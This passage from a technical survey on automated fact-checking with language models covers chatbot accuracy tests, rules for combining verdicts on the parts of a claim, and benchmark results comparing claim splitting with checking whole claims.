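Many people ask a chatbot rather than run a research system, and the chatbot combines memory with web search in ways its maker doesn't fully disclose. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day and scoring the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance on civic matters. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report.

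According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive civic questions, such as those on voter ID and asylum support. In most of the mistakes, chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, or applied a rule from one UK nation to the whole UK. Repeating the questions daily also showed that answers sometimes changed from one day to the next, which a single benchmark run would not show. The 22 questions are too few to give a precise error rate.

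Viral fakes were harder. In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about AI-generated images, wars and the royal family, both before and after Full Fact had published articles about those claims. Publishing a fact-check online therefore didn't guarantee that a chatbot would use it.

In the same month, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported more favourable results from a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked chatbots and search tools about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than ordinary search engines to pass them on, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

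## Judging the parts and combining the results

Once a system has evidence for each part of a claim, it judges the parts and combines the judgements into an overall verdict. Two reasonable aggregation rules can give opposite verdicts on the same judgements.

### Scoring one part

Many verifiers are natural language inference models, which estimate how likely a passage is to support a statement, contradict it or do neither. A general language model can also make this judgment. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether the evidence supported a sub-claim, and used the probability it assigned to the word "Supported" as a score.

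Small verifiers can't process a long document at once, so Kamoi and colleagues split the web pages in WiCE into chunks of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They scored each sub-claim against every chunk and kept the highest score, so one supporting passage is enough. This makes sense because most of a page is usually about something else. But the method can't combine facts from two chunks, and each extra chunk is another chance to accept a false sub-claim. The evidence for a WiCE claim fills about seven chunks, so if a verifier wrongly accepts a false sub-claim on 2% of chunks, and these mistakes are independent, the method accepts that sub-claim about 13% of the time.

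Kamoi's team also tried giving the verifier the seven most relevant sentences together. Its accuracy on sub-claims rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, close to the 87.7% it reached with sentences picked by human annotators. People scored 94.4%, so most of the remaining gap came from errors in judging the evidence rather than selecting it.

Retrieved sentences that are irrelevant to the sub-claim can distort the combined verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a checker for scientific claims that scores five retrieved sentences. If one supports the claim and four are irrelevant, a plain average over all three outcomes (support, contradiction and neither) would give "not enough evidence". The checker therefore ignores the "neither" probabilities and weights the other two by each sentence's relevance. It returns "support" if the support score is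 at least 0.52 and exceeds the contradiction score. In tuning, this method had a macro-F1 of 72.4, compared with 64.5 for a rule based on the strongest sentence and 57.1 for one based on the top-ranked sentence.

### Rules for combining the scores

*MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small verifier for checking text against documents, gives an example of a case an aggregation rule must handle. The claim is that some airlines say weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labour one. A decomposer splits the sentence into four facts, and the source supports three of them but not the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather.

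The strictest rule requires every part to hold. In the *MiniCheck* experiments with splitting, one unsupported fact made the whole claim unsupported. Taking the lowest score gives the same verdict if the cut-off is the same, because the lowest score clears the cut-off only when every score does. It also provides a number for ranking claims. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) takes the highest score instead, because its scores measure contradiction. Two language models rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim in a news summary, and the summary gets the score of its worst claim so that supported claims don't dilute one severe error.

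Kamoi's team found the lowest score too sensitive to mistakes by the verifier or the decomposer, so they used the harmonic mean instead. For scores s₁ to sₙ, this is n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ), and low scores reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average. Hu and colleagues also used the harmonic mean, with a cut-off of 0.5. FActScore uses the share of parts that the evidence supports.

Suppose a verifier gives the four parts of a claim scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

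| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts must hold | 0.3 is below 0.5 | one part fails | not supported |
| Lowest score | smallest of the four | 0.30 | not supported |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.22 | not supported |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (3/0.9 + 1/0.3) | 0.60 | supported |
| Ordinary average | 3.0 / 4 | 0.75 | supported |
| Share supported | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | supported |

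The strict rules give the right verdict if the fourth part is false, while the harmonic mean does if that part is true and the verifier missed a paraphrase. When the other three parts score 0.9, the harmonic mean rejects the claim only if the fourth scores below 0.21. With seven other parts at 0.9, that cutoff drops to 0.12, so the harmonic mean is more likely to miss a false detail in a long claim.

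Most of these rules are power means of the scores, ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) makes strictness adjustable by varying p. It criticises the usual share-of-parts score for assuming that each verdict has the same effect on the result. Varying p doesn't fix that, because every part still has the same weight.

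The best comparison of these rules on the same parts comes from outside fact-checking. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimated whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a bug. It split the claim that the agent succeeded into conditions, had a model give its confidence in each, and tried several ways of combining those confidences. The table covers 192 runs on office-software tasks. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one.

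| Rule | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Lowest score | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary average | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The product gave much more realistic confidence figures, but it was slightly worse at separating successes from failures. On 187 software repairs it again had a lower calibration error than the other two, but all three ranked runs barely better than chance. Models tend to be overconfident about agents' work, and multiplying always lowers the total, so part of the product's advantage may come from correcting that overconfidence.

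Some claims join their parts with "or" or "if" instead of "and". *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a system whose decomposer also returns a logical formula, so that "A or B" needs only one true part. If the formula is malformed, the system takes a majority vote over the parts, which would accept a claim with one false part in four. The system also turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B", the standard translation in logic. This makes any "if" claim with a false condition count as true, such as "If the 1956 Republicans had opposed the minimum wage, Eisenhower would have lost."

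The last option is another model call, in which the model reads the claim, its parts, the verdict on each part and often the evidence, then writes an overall verdict. Unlike the fixed rules, the model can give a central fact more weight than a detail. But, as with a chain of thought, the reader can't inspect how the model reached its verdict.

### How errors add up

The errors caused by a strict rule, which requires every part of a claim to hold, are easy to calculate. Suppose a claim has four parts and the verifier judges each part correctly 90% of the time, whether the part is true or false, with independent errors.

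A true claim passes only if the verifier gets all four parts right, which happens 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. A claim with one false part passes only if the verifier accepts the three true parts and wrongly accepts the false one, which happens 0.9³ × 0.1 = 7% of the time. The system therefore rejects such a claim 93% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of 66% and 93%, or 79%.

| Number of parts | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part rejected | Balanced accuracy |
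|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% | 79% |
| 8 | 43% | 95% | 69% |

The losses are all on true claims. With four parts, the verifier would have to judge about 96% of the parts correctly for the system to match a verifier that judges whole claims with 90% accuracy. A looser rule doesn't help, because accepting claims with at least three supported parts out of four passes 95% of true claims but also 75% of claims with one false part.

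Single parts are easier to judge than whole claims, which offsets some of the loss. When Kamoi's team gave GPT-4 the right evidence, it judged 92% of 100 sub-claims correctly but only 77% of 100 whole claims. However, WiCE claims have three parts on average, and a fully supported claim is judged correctly only if every part is. If errors were independent, that would happen about 78% of the time (0.92³), which is almost the same as when GPT-4 judged whole claims. Accuracy would be higher for claims with an unsupported part.

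Errors are rarely independent, because the parts of a claim often share their evidence. If a search returns the 1928 Republican platform instead of the 1956 one, the verifier may get several parts wrong together. Under a strict rule, this rejects fewer true claims than the same number of errors spread over many claims. If the errors on true claims always coincide, 90% of true claims pass, compared with 66% if the errors are independent. If they never coincide, only 60% pass, because each part causes a different 10% of the claims to fail.

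False claims are affected less, and the system rejects between 90% and 100% of them whatever the pattern of errors. A verifier could plausibly be too strict on some claims and too lenient on others. If it rejects every part of a tenth of the true claims and accepts every part of a tenth of the false ones, the balanced accuracy is 90%, the same as for one judgement, so splitting doesn't change the accuracy.

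Overlap between the parts causes a related problem for the product rule. For example, the last of SAFE's four parts for the statement about Longwood House implies the other three. If the verifier is 90% sure of each, the probability that all four are true is also 90%, but the product is 66%. King and colleagues note that the product can count the same doubt several times in this way. They describe an exact alternative, which estimates each part's probability assuming the earlier parts are true, but didn't use it because it needs more complicated prompts.

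WiCE shows that support for one part of a claim is often correlated with support for the others. About 56% of its sub-claims are supported. If the parts were independent, roughly 17% of three-part claims would be fully supported, but 33% of all claims in the dataset are.

Hu and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, where kₒ is the original claim and k_d an average part. Let eᵣ be the chance that one search misleads the verifier, Eᵣ the accumulated chance over all the searches, and E_d the chance of a bad split. The gain from splitting is then

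A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − Eᵣ) − A(kₒ) × (1 − eᵣ).

Suppose one search misleads the verifier 5% of the time, so at least one of four searches does so 19% of the time, and 5% of splits are bad. If splitting raises the verifier's accuracy from 75% to 90%, the system scores about 70% with splitting and 71% without it. If the verifier starts at 65% and still reaches 90%, the system scores about 70% with splitting and 62% without it, so weak verifiers have more to gain from splitting.

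The formula is only a rough model, and Hu's team didn't measure the error terms separately. It also counts every error as a wrong verdict, but under a strict rule many errors don't change the verdict. If a claim has a false part, wrongly rejecting one of its true parts still leads to the right verdict.

### A test with correct and incorrect labels on the parts

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of misjudging sub-claims from the effect of badly matched evidence. They used 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, including the Germanwings crash of 2015. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims with the FActScore prompt, and the team checked the sub-claims by hand. The evidence came from news articles published within about two days of each event.

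Three doctoral students labelled the sub-claims true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified each label. On the 300 sub-claims that more than one of them labelled, agreement was 0.81 on Bennett's S, which corrects for chance. The researchers then gave Qwen3-14B the claim, its sub-claims and the evidence, and asked it whether the claim was true or false. They left out rumours whose overall label was unverified, leaving 274 based on the shares they report.

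The prompt either repeated all the evidence after every part or gave each part only its own evidence sentences, which the students had marked. The parts had no labels, correct labels or labels predicted by a model. Qwen scored a macro-F1 of 0.564 on the unsplit claim, and the table shows its scores with splitting.

| Evidence for each part | No labels | Correct labels | Labels predicted by Qwen |
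|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, repeated | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.434 |
| Its own evidence | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.596 |

With correct labels and each part's own evidence, splitting raised the score by a statistically significant 0.063. It corrected about two wrong verdicts for every correct one it made wrong. With repeated evidence, the gain on the main test was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Splitting with each part's own evidence but no labels scored slightly below the unsplit claim, so short, well-chosen passages alone were not enough.

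Replacing the correct labels with predicted ones lowered the score by 0.031 with matched evidence and by 0.153 with repeated evidence. A score of 0.434 is hardly better than the score from always answering "true", which would be about 0.41 because most of these rumours are true.

The researchers ran smaller tests on two other datasets, which had neither labels nor matched evidence for the parts. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, adding the list of parts and repeating the evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, the score fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance. Neither test used a full decompose-then-verify pipeline, because no verifier judged the parts first.

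Akhter and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is matching evidence to each part. Their results fit that reading, but the study has weaknesses. The runs with predicted labels used only the test portion of the rumours, about 55 claims, while the runs with correct labels used all of them. Some of the difference between the two columns may therefore come from the claims rather than the labels. In the matched setup, students had always picked the evidence sentences, even when the labels were predicted, whereas a real system would have to find them.

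Repeating all the evidence for each part also makes the prompt very long, and the team cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens, so length may partly explain the poor scores with repeated evidence. The prompts also differed, as only the one for unsplit claims told the model to "avoid requiring perfection". All the claim-level results come from one model, because Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 failed to follow the structured input. The final verdict always came from a model call, so the study doesn't show how well a fixed rule would have done.

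Even with the correct answer for every part, Qwen's score, the best of all, was only 0.627, with a balanced accuracy of 66%. Better judgements on the parts can't raise this score, so the remaining errors must come from the step that combines them or from rumour labels that don't follow from the labels on the parts.

### When the evidence leaves a part open

A verifier that can't settle a part may abstain by returning "unverified" or "not enough evidence". Under a strict rule, an abstention does less harm than a wrong verdict. If the verifier wrongly labels one part of a true claim false, the rule labels the whole claim false, whereas an abstention leaves the claim open for a person or another search to settle.

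Suppose the verifier in the four-part example abstains on the 10% of parts that it would otherwise have got wrong. It still accepts 66% of true claims, but it leaves the other 34% open instead of calling them false. It rejects 90% of the claims with one false part and leaves the other 10% open. None of its verdicts is wrong, yet a benchmark that counts open claims as errors gives it a balanced accuracy of 78%, slightly less than the 79% for the verifier that always guesses.

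Akhter's team saw signs of this when they compared labels from Qwen with labels from a graph neural network, a much smaller model trained on their data. The network did worse at labeling sub-claims, with a macro-F1 of 45.8 on a 100-point scale against Qwen's 56.9. It abstained on 35% of them, compared with 16% for Qwen. With matched evidence, the final verdicts were still about equally good (0.584 with the network's labels, 0.596 with Qwen's), which the researchers attribute to the network's abstentions.

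This is suggestive at most, because the test had only about 55 claims and the network's scores varied widely between runs. The network labeled only 13 of the 240 sub-claims false and was right about two of them. Qwen labeled 58 false and was right about 16. These figures are themselves doubtful, since they imply 51 false sub-claims in the test portion, while the dataset's description implies about 21. Still, a verifier that rarely labels anything false will miss most false claims, even if its other answers are safe.

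The aggregation rule must count an undecided part as unsupported, keep it as unknown or drop it.

| Treatment of an open part | Three parts true, one open | Two parts true, one false, one open |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as unsupported | not supported | not supported |
| Keep it as unknown | not enough evidence | false |
| Drop it and judge the rest | true | false |

Counting an uncertain part as unsupported suits checking a summary against its source, where every statement should have support. Keeping it as unknown is the natural choice for claims about the world, and *TRUST Agents* does this when the formula allows it. Dropping it is risky. *Adaptive Rigor* warns that a verifier that answers only "yes" and "unsure" can produce an inflated score, and one that is unsure about everything leaves nothing to score.

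A rule based on scores can also give an open part a middling value. King and colleagues' prompt tells the model not to treat missing evidence as proof of falsehood, and mentions 50% as a neutral starting point. If the open part scores 0.5 and three other parts score 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.75 and the product is 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5, the harmonic mean rule accepts the claim and the product rule rejects it.

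Datasets also differ in how unconfirmed parts count. In Hu's tests, a WiCE claim with partial support counted as unsupported, while a Bing Chat answer with unconfirmed claims still counted as supported unless annotators had found a refuted claim in it.

The drawback of keeping unresolved parts as unknown is that there are so many of them. When Song and colleagues checked VeriScore claims against search results, 40% were inconclusive. If each part of a four-part claim independently had the same 40% chance of being inconclusive, the evidence would settle all four parts only 13% of the time. Reporting every claim with an unresolved part as "not enough evidence" is accurate but not very useful.

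A good rule would also consider why the evidence is missing. If a web search finds nothing on whether the 1956 platform supported asylum for refugees, the part is open. If the system has read the entire platform and found no mention of refugees, the part is false, because the claim is about what that document contains. The label "not enough evidence" doesn't distinguish these two cases. In Akhter's data, the students likewise used "unverified" both when they found no evidence and when the evidence conflicted.

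### Why no simple rule gives "half true"

Professional fact-checkers don't rate a claim by counting its true parts, which would make a claim with half its parts true half true. PolitiFact says that when a statement makes several assertions, it looks at the pieces and then rates the overall accuracy.

One false part can matter very little. In Akhter's data, a tweet reported that a Germanwings Airbus "carrying 148 people" had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. There were 150 people on board, so one of the four sub-claims is false, and a rule that requires every part to be true would label the tweet false. The dataset labels it true because the crash itself was the important news. The same mistake would matter much more in a claim about how many people had died.

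A claim can also be less than fully true when all its parts are true. Both statistics in the Biden claim that Chen and colleagues discuss were correct, yet PolitiFact rated it Half True. All four sub-claims about the 1956 platform are true, and PolitiFact rated that claim Mostly True. Other claims with only true parts are true. A rule that uses only the verdicts on the parts must give all of these claims the same rating, so it will get some of them wrong.

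The missing information is often something the claim leaves out. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for an online census. People would need the gadgets, but the government was going to supply them. No sub-claim taken from the claim would be false.

Implied sub-questions can account for the omission, but the result then depends on how many questions the decomposer writes. A simple rule might divide the share of "yes" answers into six equal bands, one for each PolitiFact rating. For the 1956 claim, a system might ask about each policy and also whether the list gives a fair picture of the platform. The answer to that last question is no.

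| How the decomposer splits the 1956 claim | "Yes" answers | Rating under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One question on all the policies, one on fairness | 1 of 2 | Half True |
| One question on each of the four named policies, one on fairness | 4 of 5 | Mostly True |
| One question on each of the meme's seven policies, one on fairness | 7 of 8 | True |

The facts are the same in each row, and only the number of questions changes. The middle row matches PolitiFact's rating by luck. The rule also assumes that "yes" always supports the claim, which isn't true for a question such as "Does the list leave out conservative positions?"

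How the speaker uses a fact matters too. Before one of Barack Obama's State of the Union speeches, PolitiFact's staff had confirmed the job figures he was likely to cite. They still couldn't choose between Half True and Mostly True, and decided the rating would depend on how directly he linked the figures to his own policies. A sub-claim about the figures would be true in either case.

A final model call could in principle take all this into account by reading the whole claim and deciding which parts matter. So far, though, models have been poor at verdicts between true and false, such as "conflicting". When Sinha and Shrestha split numerical claims, they averaged the scores of the whole claim and its parts so that the whole could make up for a bad split, but splitting still didn't help. Another of their methods, which pooled the scores of all the reasoning chains that reached the same verdict,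 raised the F1 on "conflicting" claims only from 12.7 to 18.0.

Any system is also limited in how well it can match these ratings, because people set them case by case using their own judgement. *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, from the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL, lists the questions that three editors discuss before they vote on a rating, which needs two votes. One is whether the statement is literally true, which a sub-claim verifier could help to answer. Others are whether there is another way to read the statement and how the editors have handled similar statements before. The editors sometimes disagree over neighbouring ratings such as half true and mostly true, according to an account from the American Press Institute. A system that misses the final rating by one step on such a claim may have given the rating that one of the editors voted for.

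## What happens when both approaches are tested on the same claims

In 2023 tests, splitting claims mostly worked better than checking them whole. In later tests with stronger models, splitting often added little or lowered accuracy. A few multi-step systems still beat a single model call on claims that link several facts.

### Early results in favour of splitting

Pan and colleagues tested ProgramFC, which turns a claim into a small program, on HoVer and on the FEVEROUS claims that need only text as evidence. They compared it with Google's FLAN-T5 and with Codex, each judging the whole claim in one step. ProgramFC itself uses both models. Codex writes the programs, and FLAN-T5 carries out their steps. Every method could use at most 20 worked examples. In the open-book setting, each search returned the ten best paragraphs from Wikipedia. The scores are macro-F1.

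| Claims | Evidence | FLAN-T5, whole claim | Codex, whole claim | ProgramFC, one program | ProgramFC, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, 2-hop | gold | 73.7 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| HoVer, 3-hop | gold | 65.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| HoVer, 4-hop | gold | 58.1 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| FEVEROUS | gold | 90.8 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| HoVer, 2-hop | open book | 69.0 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 70.3 |
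| HoVer, 3-hop | open book | 60.2 | 56.6 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
| HoVer, 4-hop | open book | 55.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| FEVEROUS | open book | 63.7 | 62.6 | 67.8 | 68.1 |

With gold evidence and a single program, splitting claims gains one point or less over FLAN-T5 alone, except on 4-hop claims, where it gains 7.6 points. Even that overstates the value of splitting, because Codex, the better of the two models, wrote the programs. Codex scored 63.5 on the 4-hop claims without any program, only about two points below the score with splitting. The 14.9% improvement that Pan et al. report on these claims is a relative gain over FLAN-T5 from a vote of five programs, and corresponds to 8.7 points.

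ProgramFC's plans helped small models most. On 4-hop claims, an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 following programs written by Codex did about as well as an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 that judged each claim whole. ProgramFC also found better evidence, because it can search for a name that an earlier step identified. This step-by-step search improved the recall of gold paragraphs by 37.1% on 4-hop claims.

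Pan's team tested chain-of-thought prompting only with no evidence given to the model, using InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting scored higher than ProgramFC on 2-hop claims (57.2 against 54.3) and on FEVEROUS (61.1 against 59.7), while ProgramFC was ahead by about a point or less on longer claims. Nearly all the HoVer scores were close to the 50 expected from guessing, so these differences mean little. The paper reports that a chain of thought scored 2.7 points higher on average than a direct answer, but the difference between its scores is 1.4 points, and 2.7 is the relative gain in per cent.

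In the same year, Zhang and Gao tested chain-of-thought reasoning more fairly by letting one version of it search the web. They ran five methods on GPT-3.5, using two datasets. RAWFC contains 200 test claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, with three possible verdicts, and LIAR contains 1,251 from PolitiFact, with six. Two of the methods were HiSS, which splits the claim and asks follow-up questions about each part, and ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching without splitting the claim first.

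| Method | RAWFC, F1 | RAWFC, recall | LIAR, F1 | LIAR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.5 | 48.5 | 27.0 | 25.1 |
| Chain of thought | 44.4 | 46.6 | 23.7 | 24.2 |
| Chain of thought after searching for the claim | 49.2 | 51.4 | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| ReAct | 49.8 | 48.5 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| HiSS | 53.9 | 54.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |

Plain chain of thought did worse than a direct answer on both datasets, LIAR and RAWFC. Zhang and Gao examined 40 of its wrong verdicts and found that it had skipped a necessary point in 60% of them and invented a fact in 43%. HiSS had the best F1 score on both datasets, but its lead was smaller in balanced accuracy (recall averaged over the verdict classes). On that measure it led ReAct by 2.3 points on LIAR and chain of thought with search by three points, or about six claims, on RAWFC.

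HiSS could also search for each of its questions, whereas the chain-of-thought method had only one search, on the claim itself. When Zhang and Gao removed the splitting step but kept the questions, the RAWFC score fell by 1.5 points, or about three claims. Checking each part in a single step, without the follow-up questions, lowered the original score by 2.9 points. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from asking questions and searching for answers rather than from splitting.

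### MiniCheck: twice the cost for the same accuracy

*MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting with GPT-4 and seven small specialised verifiers. Its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten datasets that pair sentences, mostly written by language models, with documents that may or may not support them. A model split each sentence into two to four facts, the verifier checked each fact, and the sentence counted as supported only if all its facts were supported.

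Splitting the claims raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and the cost of running it on the 13,000 test claims from $107 to $212. Four of the small verifiers improved and three got worse, with changes ranging from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3. The paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, because it multiplies time and cost by two to four across the datasets.

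This result applies to judging evidence that the system already has, and the paper notes that splitting may still be necessary to find that evidence. Splitting also has little use on this benchmark, because a verifier that only has to find one matching passage doesn't need a list of facts. The benchmark's design assumes that a single document is enough to confirm any supported claim, and Rao and Callison-Burch found mostly direct matching of passages in the reasoning chains they took from it.

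### Reasoning-CV: training a model to reason through the whole claim

Zheng and Lee (2025) argued for skipping the splitting stage and training the model to write better chains of thought. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 55,489 training claims with gold evidence. Almost half of the claims came from FEVEROUS, about a third from HoVer and the rest from HealthVer, a set of claims about COVID-19 with evidence from scientific articles.

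In the first stage, GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought for each claim after being told the correct verdict. Zheng and Lee discarded the chains that still reached the wrong verdict and trained the Llama model to imitate the remaining 50,011.

In the second stage, the Llama model wrote its own chains, one for each possible verdict. Zheng and Lee then used direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred text is the chain c that argues for the correct verdict, and the rejected text is a chain r that argues for a wrong one. In its standard form, training minimises

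−log σ( β [ log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r)) ] ).

Here p is the probability the model gives to a chain, p₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write c and less likely to write r. After one round, the improved model wrote new pairs for a second round. The whole process took about 43 hours on one graphics card.

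Giving the model a verdict before it wrote its chains improved scores in both stages. When GPT-4o wrote its chains without knowing the answer, the first-stage score on HealthVer fell from 74.1 to 70.8. When the Llama model wrote its second-stage chains without being assigned a verdict, the score on HoVer fell from 84.3 to 80.0. Zheng and Lee think that a model assigned the wrong verdict writes forced, inconsistent arguments, and that learning to avoid them makes its other chains more consistent.

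The table gives macro-F1 with gold evidence on claims the models hadn't seen.

| Method | FEVEROUS | HoVer, 2-hop | HoVer, 3-hop | HoVer, 4-hop | HealthVer, two verdicts | HealthVer, three verdicts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore pipeline (GPT-4o-mini) | 85.6 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.6 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 | 67.9 | 58.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompt | 90.8 | 81.4 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 70.3 | 52.6 | 74.4 |
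| o1-preview | 89.4 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 62.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 8B | 90.3 | 74.2 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 8B, chain-of-thought prompt | 87.1 | 74.1 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 52.1 | 67.8 |
| Llama 8B after stage 1 | 93.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 75.7 | 73.1 | 64.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 8B after stage 2 | 95.5 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 82.1 |

The chain-of-thought prompt alone did not raise scores on average. It raised GPT-4o's score by between half a point and 2.4 points on four of the six tests, but lowered it by 5.7 points on the three-verdict version of HealthVer. It also lowered the untrained Llama model's average by 3.1 points. The trained model's lead therefore comes from its training, which added ten points in the first stage and 4.3 in the second.

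Zheng and Lee conclude that reasoning through the whole claim can work better than splitting it, but their main comparison doesn't support this very well. The FActScore pipeline ran on GPT-4o-mini, because it needs tens of calls per claim and GPT-4o would have been too expensive. The 5.7-point gap between the pipeline and GPT-4o therefore includes the difference between a small model and a large one, and the table has no score for GPT-4o-mini judging whole claims. They copied the scores for two other splitting systems, PACAR and ProgramFC, from earlier papers. For ProgramFC, they used the scores for one program rather than the mostly higher scores for a vote of five.

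The trained model also had an advantage over every other system in the table because it had learned from thousands of claims in the same three datasets. On five tests from datasets it hadn't trained on, it averaged 79.7 and GPT-4o averaged 78.2. On LLM-AggreFact, GPT-4o was ahead, with 79.4 against 77.1. The comparison didn't include a splitting system trained with the same effort.

A less prominent comparison in the same paper is better evidence. Zheng and Lee ran the same 7-billion-parameter verifier, MiniCheck-7B, on whole claims and on parts of those claims written by GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over the five tests with two verdicts, it scored 73.3 on whole claims and 65.7 on split ones. On HoVer, splitting lowered the score by 4.2 points for 2-hop claims, 10.0 for 3-hop claims and 13.9 for 4-hop claims.

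This is the opposite of ProgramFC's results, where splitting helped most on 4-hop claims. The difference may come from how the systems split claims. HoVer's longer claims use descriptions in place of names, so one part often refers to someone identified in another part. ProgramFC passes answers from one step to the next, whereas the other system's verifier judged each part on its own.

In the open-book setting, Zheng and Lee's system also splits the claim. It searches Google for each sub-claim and keeps the top paragraph, and then the model reasons through the whole claim. Every method they ran received this evidence. GPT-4o averaged 58.5, the FActScore pipeline 54.8 and the trained model 59.9. On 4-hop claims, the trained model scored 49.9, which is no better than guessing and below the untrained version's 58.4. PACAR's published score on those claims is 63.8, but it used different evidence.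 Zheng and Lee warn that search results often don't contain enough evidence to settle a claim, so the dataset's label may no longer be the right answer.

### Multi-step systems on GPT-4o-mini

*ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch between models by running a single call and several multi-step systems on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. All received gold evidence and none could search the web. The test claims were the 4,000 validation claims from HoVer and 4,071 claims from EX-FEVER, a dataset of claims written by summarising and altering text from linked Wikipedia pages.

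| System (macro-F1) | HoVer, 2-hop | HoVer, 3-hop | HoVer, 4-hop | EX-FEVER, 2-hop | EX-FEVER, 3-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call on the whole claim | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| HiSS | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 74.9 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 75.3 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 75.1 |
| StepByStepFV | 77.9 | 73.4 | 69.9 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| BiDeV | 80.1 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| ReflectFact without re-checking its reasoning | 80.7 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 84.0 | 76.7 |
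| ReflectFact | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 86.7 | 80.6 |

HiSS and Factcheck-GPT, which mainly split the claim and check the parts, did worse than a single model call on every group of HoVer claims. StepByStepFV, which Vladika and colleagues designed for medical claims, and BiDeV, which fills in missing names before splitting, beat the single call by about one point on 4-hop claims. With 1,039 claims in that group, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

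On EX-FEVER, every multi-step system beat the single call, including the simple splitters. Zhao's team don't explain why the results differ between the two datasets. HoVer's hidden names may be part of the reason, but the team didn't test this.

ReflectFact has the highest score in every column. Like BiDeV, it first replaces descriptions in the claim with names from the evidence. It then writes a question about each part of the claim, answers the questions from the evidence, and gives the model all the answers in one prompt to reach a verdict. During this process, it re-examines each step of the reasoning and repeats the step if the model finds a mistake. It also compares an answer based on the evidence with the model's answer from memory. If the two agree, the model may have ignored the evidence, so it must answer again and quote the passage it relies on.

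The first check matters because replacing a description with a name can remove the error that a checker is looking for. In one claim, an earlier system replaced "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with *War Dogs*, which came out in 2016, so the rewritten claim no longer contained the wrong year.

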